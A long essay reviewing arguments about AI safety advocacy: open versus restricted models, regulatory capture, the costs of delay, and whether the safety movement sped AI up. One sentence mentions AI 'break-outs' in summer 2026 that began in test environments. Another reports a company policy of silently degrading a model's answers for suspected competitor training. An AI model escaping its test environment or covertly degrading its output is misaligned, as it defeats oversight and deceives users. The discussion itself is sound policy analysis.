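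Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee would have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would keep full access. They could alter the model, study it and use it to build better ones, which would put them further ahead of everyone else. Outsiders would then have strong reasons to steal a copy, bribe or blackmail an employee, or spend about $100 million training their own if they could afford it. The most powerful technology would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. Howard calls this an "Age of Dislightenment" because it would reverse the Enlightenment's spread of knowledge and power to ordinary people.

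Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. People who caused harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model can't do harm until someone uses it. This distinction is harder to defend now that developers run models as agents while training and testing them, and the break-outs of summer 2026 began in test environments. Howard's argument about power doesn't depend on the distinction and remains a serious one.

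Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, though he was more worried about AI's dangers. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. Konwinski thinks this is a reason to have more researchers looking for faults, since medicine and aviation became safer when people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He criticizes an Anthropic policy that allowed it to silently degrade its product's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. He proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons where academics could use frontier-scale computers without joining a private laboratory.

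Konwinski's explanation weakens Petti's, though. He thinks power is concentrating "not by design" but because of the incentives of a few organisations and the cost of frontier research. Training a new version of a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, whereas thousands of companies could have afforded Howard's 2023 figure of $100 million. If cost is the main cause of the concentration, universities still couldn't afford to train a frontier model even if every safety law were repealed.

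The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest version of the argument in April 2025. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool comparable to electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. It distinguishes two ways of dealing with dangerous uses. Nonproliferation limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience improves society's ability to withstand harm from any source.

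They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost of matching a given capability keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. They also think it would create single points of failure. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a few companies hold all the expertise, only their researchers have the deep access that some safety research requires.

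Their recommendations overlap with those of safety advocates more than Petti's framing suggests. They support some policies regardless of how AI develops, including transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They treat open model releases separately, because these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such releases cautiously and being ready to change course. Their support for openness, like the advocates' support for restriction, therefore depends on a forecast of how AI will develop.

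### Design choices that might weaken control

Petti's introduction has only one sentence on the claim about design choices, but other writers have described choices that would fit it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution to shape its model Claude. The constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, objects to it in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), arguing that Anthropic is in effect teaching Claude that it may be conscious. He thinks a system that believes it has rights of its own may be impossible to control.

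Narayanan and Kapoor worry that companies that don't trust their users may try to prevent misuse by training a model to make safety decisions by itself. They may then give it more private information to base those decisions on, such as a user's search history. The model would then have more autonomy and more access to data.

Their example supports Petti better than Suleyman's does. Suleyman also expects systems more capable than all of humanity, which is why he wants to keep them from thinking of themselves as conscious. Belief in superintelligence can therefore lead to opposite design choices.

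### Where the left agrees with *Reason*

Writers on the left have made parts of the same case. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) used Torres's work and the term TESCREAL to explain technology billionaires' beliefs more than a year before Petti did. Gebru and Torres argued in their paper on TESCREAL that the movement to build human-level AI centralises power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

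Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, comes closest to Petti on policy. Writing for the left-wing site Truthout, Scott compared a July 2026 letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, which called for wider adoption of open-weight models, with the "pacing" statement by employees of frontier companies from the same month. Scott thinks the pacing proposal could make the few companies that build frontier AI indispensable for defining its dangers and writing the rules. Petti also fears that a few firms will control the technology in the name of safety.

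These critics disagree about the remedy. Petti defends uncontrolled research because he thinks the public needs it. Scott sees the open-weight letter as another corporate project that would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life. He expects the two letters together to produce a "two-tier arrangement". Gebru and Torres want researchers to abandon all-purpose systems and work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. The worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss as industry lobbying because left and right share it, but their agreement does not support Petti's view that freer research would make people safer.

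### Whether advocates ask for a monopoly

None of the movement's main proposals is for a monopoly, a market with one seller. Transparency laws would apply to every large developer, Amodei wants evaluators inside all the frontier companies, and PauseAI wants its halt to include the leading companies. The movement is also requesting outside supervision, so "unaccountable" is a poor description. Some safety groups make Petti's complaint themselves. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of trying to "consolidate power".

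The charge of regulatory capture makes more sense as a prediction than as a claim about motives. A licence would cost a start-up a larger share of its income than it would cost Google, and officials who depend on a few companies for expertise may come to protect them. Howard fears that a licensing board that decides who may build frontier models could become the most powerful group in the world. Advocates can't answer this concern by pointing to their good intentions. Critics need to specify which proposal would have this effect, because requiring developers to publish a safety framework is very different from requiring a licence to train a model.

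In the argument over open-weight models, both sides could be right about different proposals. In July 2026 Anthropic said that it opposed a ban on open-weight models, and Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt replied that the company just wanted to ban everything that makes them good. Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint in *AI #179 Part 2*, that critics accuse a bill of "killing open source" even when it puts no restrictions on open models and expensive requirements on closed laboratories. A law can, however, prevent open releases without mentioning them, for instance by making developers liable for whatever strangers do with a downloaded model.

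In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan ask where supporters of strong intervention would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each new release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for government power to grow as AI improves unless supporters state a limit. It is reasonable to ask this of advocates who describe transparency laws as a first step. But the question doesn't show that the first step is a mistake, since the information that companies disclose might also persuade legislators that nothing stricter is necessary.

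### If attack is easier than defence

The case for openness assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers when everyone has the same capability. Kapoor and Narayanan state that their argument about misuse depends on this balance. Programs that automatically search software for flaws are a good precedent for them. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that attackers had the advantage for a time in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk if AI gave attackers the advantage again.

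Giving attackers and defenders the same AI model doesn't guarantee that they will be evenly matched. Suppose a hospital's software has 20 serious flaws, and a free model gives anyone who runs it a 90% chance of spotting each one. The hospital would find and repair 18 on average. An attacker needs only one, and if the attacker's search is independent of the hospital's, the attacker has about an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw that the hospital missed. If the model instead has fixed blind spots, so that everyone who runs it finds the same 18 flaws, the attacker finds nothing new. Both results assume that the hospital makes its repairs before the attacker looks.

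The case for openness may be weaker in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous substances. These measures are sensible, but most work equally well whether or not anyone releases a model's weights, so an open release could help an attacker somewhat while adding little to the defence.

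Contrary to Petti's conclusion, freely releasing any capability that favours attackers would make the public less safe. That would justify restricting the capability, but not giving a few companies permanent control of AI in general. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a restriction mainly delays access to the capability. They accept that tests before release could help if defenders used the delay to prepare. A government could, for example, let hospitals and software makers use a new model to repair their systems before the public gets it.

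Safety advocates fear mistakes that can't be undone, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model, and Howard warns that the effects of regulating development may also be irreversible. A restriction that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it would reduce his worry, but only if they were willing to let it lapse.

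## The argument that safety advocacy slows progress

Many opponents of AI regulation make a simpler complaint than Petti's, that caution does harm even when it works. If AI can help cure diseases, they argue, some people will die waiting for cures that governments delayed by slowing it down. They add that nobody will notice these deaths, that the rules may outlast the reasons for them, and that rival countries may not slow down at all.

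### Losses that nobody sees

The best-known version of this argument is *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He predicted that AI would give every child a tutor, help scientists find new medicines and make the whole economy grow faster. He therefore called its development and spread "a moral obligation" to current and future generations.

The losses from delay are hard to see. Reporters can find the victims of a harmful product that a regulator allowed, but when the regulator holds back a useful one, the people it would have saved die of their diseases and their families never learn that help was possible. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving too much than approving too little. This is a serious point about any safety regulator.

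Critics also doubt the forecasts that would justify slowing AI progress. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a *Reason* article responding to that year's pause letter, Bailey (2023) lists failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Bailey concludes that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

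His list is a good reason to distrust confident numbers, including those from safety advocates. But it contains only failed predictions, and if a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would survive to record it. In his annotations to Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, why people who collect false alarms leave those predictors out.

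Mangu-Ward (2024), the editor in chief of *Reason*, applied the same doubt to governments. *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* argued that if the best technologists can't see the way forward, politicians are unlikely to see it first. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank: "America did not have a Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau". The internet is a fair precedent for technologies whose faults people can repair afterwards, but safety advocates deny that advanced AI is one of them.

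A rule can also stay in force after it stops serving its purpose. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and a law that set its threshold at that size to cover a few giant companies would cover many ordinary ones. Legislators can prevent this by raising the threshold regularly or giving the law an expiry date, but they have to remember to do it, and the lawyers and officials who work on compliance will have an interest in keeping the rule.

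### A worked example

Suppose that future AI systems would prevent a million deaths a year, and that a rule delays all of this by six months. The delay costs 500,000 lives. Suppose also that the rule makes some catastrophe less likely. On average, it saves more lives than it costs if

reduction in probability × deaths in the catastrophe > 500,000.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction in probability needed to justify the delay |
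|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 percentage points |
| 50 million | 1 percentage point |
| 8 billion, roughly everyone alive | 0.00625 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000 |

A one-year delay would double each of these figures. The size of the catastrophe matters much more than the length of the delay, so people who worry about extinction accept delays that look absurd to people who worry about fraud or cyberattacks.

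However, a high estimate of the danger can't justify a delay by itself, because the answer depends above all on whether the delay reduces the risk. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of extinction is 10%. If researchers use the six months well and the chance falls to 9.9%, the rule saves 8 million lives on average, 16 times the 500,000 lost to the delay. If they learn nothing useful, the chance stays at 10% and the 500,000 lives are lost for no gain. If the delay lets a less careful rival take the lead and the chance rises to 10.1%, the average loss is 8.5 million lives.

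Andreessen complains that people who predict catastrophe never offer a testable hypothesis or explain how anyone would know that the danger was near. If a 1 in 16,000 reduction in risk is enough to justify a delay, as in the example, an advocate can defend almost any delay with a number that nobody can measure. An opponent can object by citing an equally tiny chance that the delay makes things worse. To advance the debate, both sides would need to describe what people would do with the extra months, such as repairing hospital software or correcting a known fault in a model.

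The example probably overstates the harm of slowing frontier AI development, because existing models would stay on the market and doctors and engineers could keep finding uses for them. But on these assumptions, even a one-week delay would lead to about 19,000 more deaths, so advocates of light laws still need to show that the laws cause little delay or bring some benefit.

### Drug approval and nuclear power

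Supporters of regulation introduced these two comparisons. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses suggested the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency, and Sam Altman called the nuclear commission "a great analogy", according to Mangu-Ward. Opponents see both agencies as examples of what to avoid.

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe, before the FDA could approve it for sale in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market each year by more than half. Other economists replied that the decline had begun earlier and that drug discovery had slowed in other countries too. Approval delays still led to deaths, and British patients could get some important heart drugs years before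 Americans could. But the FDA had also saved lives by keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off the American market.

Nuclear power is a better example of an unseen loss. American reactors became much slower and more expensive to build in the 1970s, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 added to the delays and costs. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors and went on burning coal, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Safety rules that changed during construction explain part of the rise in cost, as do high interest rates, weak demand for electricity and poor management. France built dozens of reactors over the same period by repeating a few standard designs. The American record shows that regulation can do great harm by delaying a safer technology, but not that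 regulation caused all of the delay.

Neither comparison applies well to disclosure laws. Drug companies and utilities have to wait for permission, which causes much of the regulatory delay. Under a typical disclosure law, an AI developer must publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, but it can release its model without approval. The comparisons apply much better to licensing, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed for AI in 2023.

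Opponents of AI disclosure laws who fear that light rules grow into heavy ones can fairly cite the history of US drug regulation. The first major federal drug law, in 1906, was largely about honest labels. Congress required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. But this took 56 years, and Congress tightened the rules after disasters, so the 1906 law probably mattered less than the disasters did.

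### What compliance costs

City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites the economist Will Rinehart's estimate that compliance with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. The range is so wide that the estimate is hard to use. The magazine also notes that current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data, not AI specifically, so the estimate is of little help in predicting what the laws that safety groups want would cost.

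Rinehart found that a business might need up to 1,140 hours, more than half a year's work for one employee, to comply with a reporting rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. That would be a burden for a start-up with ten staff but trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on a model. City Journal concludes that such fixed costs protect established companies from new ones. This is right when a rule covers both, but a law with a high training-compute threshold exempts nearly all start-ups.

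The magazine also argued that AI progress was slowing, so sweeping regulation was unnecessary. The claim of a slowdown now looks wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. When progress is faster, each month of waiting delays more benefits, but people also have less time to prepare for the dangers.

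### A rival that may not wait

Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China dominates AI globally. He would let American companies build as fast as they can, and borrows Ronald Reagan's strategy for the Cold War: "We win, they lose." President Trump made the same argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and said that winning would help to deal with the risks.

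This is a strong argument against a halt by one country, and even supporters of a slowdown accept much of it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, concedes that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Its signatories therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. They differ from Trump mainly over whether rivals could agree to slow down together and whether the winner of a race could control what it had built. Garekar (2026) also points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that China has its own approach to AI governance, so it isn't simply an unregulated competitor.

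The argument is much weaker against light rules. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that safety regulations would add at most 1–2% to training costs, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. If a 2% cost increase cut American computing power by 2%, the lead would shrink from 10 times to 9.8 times. Export controls on chips would matter far more. On Alexander's figures, they could determine whether the American advantage is 30-fold or less than twofold. His estimate of regulatory costs could be too low if engineers have to stop and wait for test results, because the lost time might cost more than the tests, but the delay would have to be long to cancel a tenfold lead.

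### Baptists and bootleggers

Some critics go further and argue that companies promote fear because regulation would protect them. Andreessen uses a comparison that economists apply to reform movements. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made fortunes because the ban removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. In the case of AI, he argues, the Baptists sincerely believe that it could destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved companies.

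The Trump administration adopted the same suspicion. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025) quotes the speech with approval in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's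 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks made claims about Anthropic's motive and its effect, and the second is doubtful as he stated it. State legislators had already introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, over five times as many as in 2022, and Mangu-Ward attributes the rush to the release of ChatGPT. Many state rules also have little to do with catastrophic risk. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism*, for example, criticizes a Colorado law that requires companies to assess the effects of using AI in significant hiring decisions. Its conservative author blames the law on progressive ideas about discrimination, and wants different rules that would keep AI tools away from children until the tools meet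 design standards.

Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Andreessen's investment firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, and AI investors and executives have put over $100 million into a super PAC. If profit is a reason to distrust Anthropic's support for some rules, it is also a reason to distrust Andreessen's opposition to them. Either side's financial interest is a reason to check its argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

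### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander answered people who think the companies' warnings are a plot. He argued that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's main evidence for the first point is the 2024 survey in which over half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016, reports the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the researchers had no company ties, so a plan to raise Anthropic's share price can hardly explain their answers. Alexander adds that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and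 refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

How worried respondents appear depends on the wording of the question, the type of average used, and who answers. In the 2023 edition of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Both groups chose to take part, but the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey are a much better guide to opinion in the field.

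Researchers can worry about AI without wanting to slow it. Grace and her colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher, which could explain part of the change.

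Alexander's second point is strong for Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. He didn't work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he clearly did not invent the fear to sell Anthropic's products. But a sincere person can still come to prefer the remedies that suit his company, so the 2013 debate doesn't show that Anthropic's lobbying today is disinterested.

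The claim that the plot would be stupid is less convincing, because a risky strategy can still succeed. A company that says its product might kill everyone does give voters a reason to ban it, and Bernie Sanders has promised a bill to pause AI development. But Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 despite its warnings, and a reputation for caution may help it attract staff and customers.

Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that the companies made up the danger. It does not refute Andreessen's theory about Baptists and bootleggers, because he assumes that many campaigners are sincere. "Strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it," Andreessen wrote of the believers. He claims that their sincerity gives cover to companies that profit from the resulting laws. His evidence is thin. He notes that the biggest American banks grew after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was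 meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he doesn't show that the law made them grow.

Some people who fear extinction think their own side has neglected this problem. The researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, wrote that he had seen little discussion by supporters of regulation about how regulatory capture might make extinction risk harder to reduce.

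A sincere advocate might even want a rule that favours the leading companies. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes a fallback plan if nobody can arrange a global pause. Companies that take safety seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then use their lead to do safety research before releasing a superintelligence. Someone who accepts that plan could sincerely support a licensing law because it would help Anthropic stay ahead. The law would shut out start-ups as effectively as one Anthropic had sought for profit.

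## The arguments that the movement sped AI up or drew attention from present harms

Some critics accuse the safety movement of speeding AI up. In their account, people who feared superintelligence helped create, fund and staff the companies now racing to build it. Other critics, mostly scholars of AI ethics, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

The story about speed has four steps:

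1. People worried about superintelligence helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. Safety-minded donors and researchers gave those companies money and staff.
3. A training method that safety researchers developed made chatbots good enough to sell.
4. Talk of superintelligence convinced investors and governments that AI was worth racing for.

Landau-Taylor (2025) tells most of this story in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine. He compares the movement to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. He thinks the outcome was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute at the time, whether warnings about superintelligence might inspire someone to build it. By his account, both found this entirely plausible and neither explained why the benefits would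 outweigh the risk. The worry was common. According to Transformer, the field worked quietly for years because it feared that publicity could set off a race.

### Three companies that grew out of a fear

There is good evidence that safety concerns influenced the founding of all three companies. *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Alexander, 2022) notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guesses that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, who could then check their work without having to race. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor calls the most important rationalist donor, also invested early.

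OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever had both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter that year, and both were among OpenAI's founders. In its founding statement, OpenAI warned of how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Alexander thinks OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind.

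Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start a rival company, much as OpenAI's founders had set out to rival Google. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community.

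The movement's money also helped AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. When Anthropic raised $580 million, most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists, according to Alexander. Landau-Taylor traces $500 million of that to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Effective altruists also invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015. Leading members of the movement began to criticise the companies publicly only in 2022.

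It is harder to say how much sooner AI advanced as a result. The movement contributed little to several of the main breakthroughs. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google also had its own deep-learning team before it bought DeepMind. Someone would probably have built large language models without the movement.

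But OpenAI bet on making language models much bigger before most of its rivals did. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3, its 2020 model, and several of his co-authors later founded Anthropic with him. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but was slow to offer it to the public until ChatGPT appeared. Without OpenAI, the commercial race might well have started a year or more later, though nobody can give a reliable figure.

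Anthropic probably did less to start that race. The company has said it trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November. Claude followed in March 2023, giving OpenAI a strong new competitor in a race that had already begun.

### A safety method that made chatbots useful

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Legg, Amodei and Paul Christiano, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people recognise easily but can't write as a formula. In their method, a person picks the better of two examples of the system's behaviour. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each example a score. The developers then train the system to behave in ways that score highly. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a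 backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The scores have a precise meaning. If two answers, A and B, have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Language models needed something like training with human feedback, because a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question by writing more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. The company used a similar method to train ChatGPT later that year.

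Training on human feedback helped OpenAI sell a chatbot, but the company had alternatives. Google researchers showed in 2021 that a model also learns to follow instructions if developers train it on many examples of tasks and correct answers. Christiano argued in 2023 that imitating good answers would have worked nearly as well, and that human feedback had sped AI up only modestly. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the Google result supports him.

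Safety researchers can't easily avoid speeding up AI. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they adopted the method quickly because it also improved the product. A safety method that made models less useful would do less to speed up AI, but companies might never use it.

### Whether warnings attract money and armies

The claim that talk of extinction drew in investors is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and the paper argues that ChatGPT explains both this growth and the increase in fear. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the authors aren't neutral, but their explanation fits the timing. It fits earlier investments less well. When Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind,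 the company had no product like ChatGPT to show them, and both already had links to people who took superintelligence seriously.

Warnings about AI's dangers haven't frightened investors away. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its share sale in November still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported. But American companies must disclose serious risks to investors, so the prospectus is poor evidence that Anthropic uses such warnings as a sales technique.

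Landau-Taylor is more worried about governments, where he thinks campaigners could repeat the mistake they made with entrepreneurs. If campaigners persuade Washington that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private companies, he predicts that the government will fund and organise AI research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has treated every powerful technology this way for a century. The same researchers would then work towards superintelligence in military laboratories.

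There are some signs of this. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, published a widely read essay predicting that the US government would start its own superintelligence project. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

Yet governments have other reasons to race. In 2017, after DeepMind's program had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI. President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax but still wants to win the race. At the end of 2026, private companies still led frontier development.

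Landau-Taylor also argues that delay would gain nothing. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so the government would be worse if superintelligence arrived in 2032 than if it arrived in 2027. Readers on the rationalists' own forum replied that he had misunderstood the purpose of delay, which most of its supporters want for technical research on controlling AI. That research can accumulate even while governments decline. Some doubted, however, that even a century of it would be enough. Others said he exaggerated how many policy groups want a pause, since many work on disclosure, safety research or the groundwork for international agreements.

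The readers disagreed about Landau-Taylor's warning of a state-run race. One wished the movement had feared this less ten years earlier, because the fear had discouraged it from trying other approaches. Another estimated annual spending at about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, and concluded that a government could speed up safety research far more easily than capabilities research. On those figures, an extra $10 billion for each would multiply safety spending by about 100 and raise capabilities spending by only 5%. But Landau-Taylor predicts that a military programme would not divide its money equally.

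Landau-Taylor's charge is most damaging by the movement's own standards, because people who think superintelligence could kill everyone have much more reason than he does to regret that AI came early. He has little reason to regret it, since he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon and regards AI as a beneficial technology.

### Too close to the industry to oppose it

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

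People move easily between the movement's funders and the AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the funder after more than six years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. His work at the funder had included investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

Money also flows back from the companies to the movement. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to charities they consider effective. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where the staff's new wealth goes. Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its share sale will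 bring the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's own forum, explains why this could matter for safety. Effective altruists joined AI companies, became rich, and now give to organisations including the ones that evaluate those companies. Such an organisation can ask whether its work is cost-effective, but even if everyone involved is honest, it may struggle to notice that its donors' interests have shaped what it counts as cost-effective.

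Some insiders want stricter rules. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's move, one commenter thought that people who influence risk assessments at AI companies should ideally sell their AI shares. An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that they had little effect on the employee's decisions, and that the good the money could do justified keeping them. The shares may have had little effect, but outsiders can't check that the way they could check a sale.

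In 2022, Alexander made the case for staying close to the AI companies. He argued that a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt the companies capable of feeling shame, and might hand the lead to others that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and admitted that he had made up the dates. He also pointed out that the companies funded good safety research and gave safety researchers access to their latest models. He said he would even accept rules allowing only three big companies to do the most advanced research, slowly and carefully, although he hated the idea.

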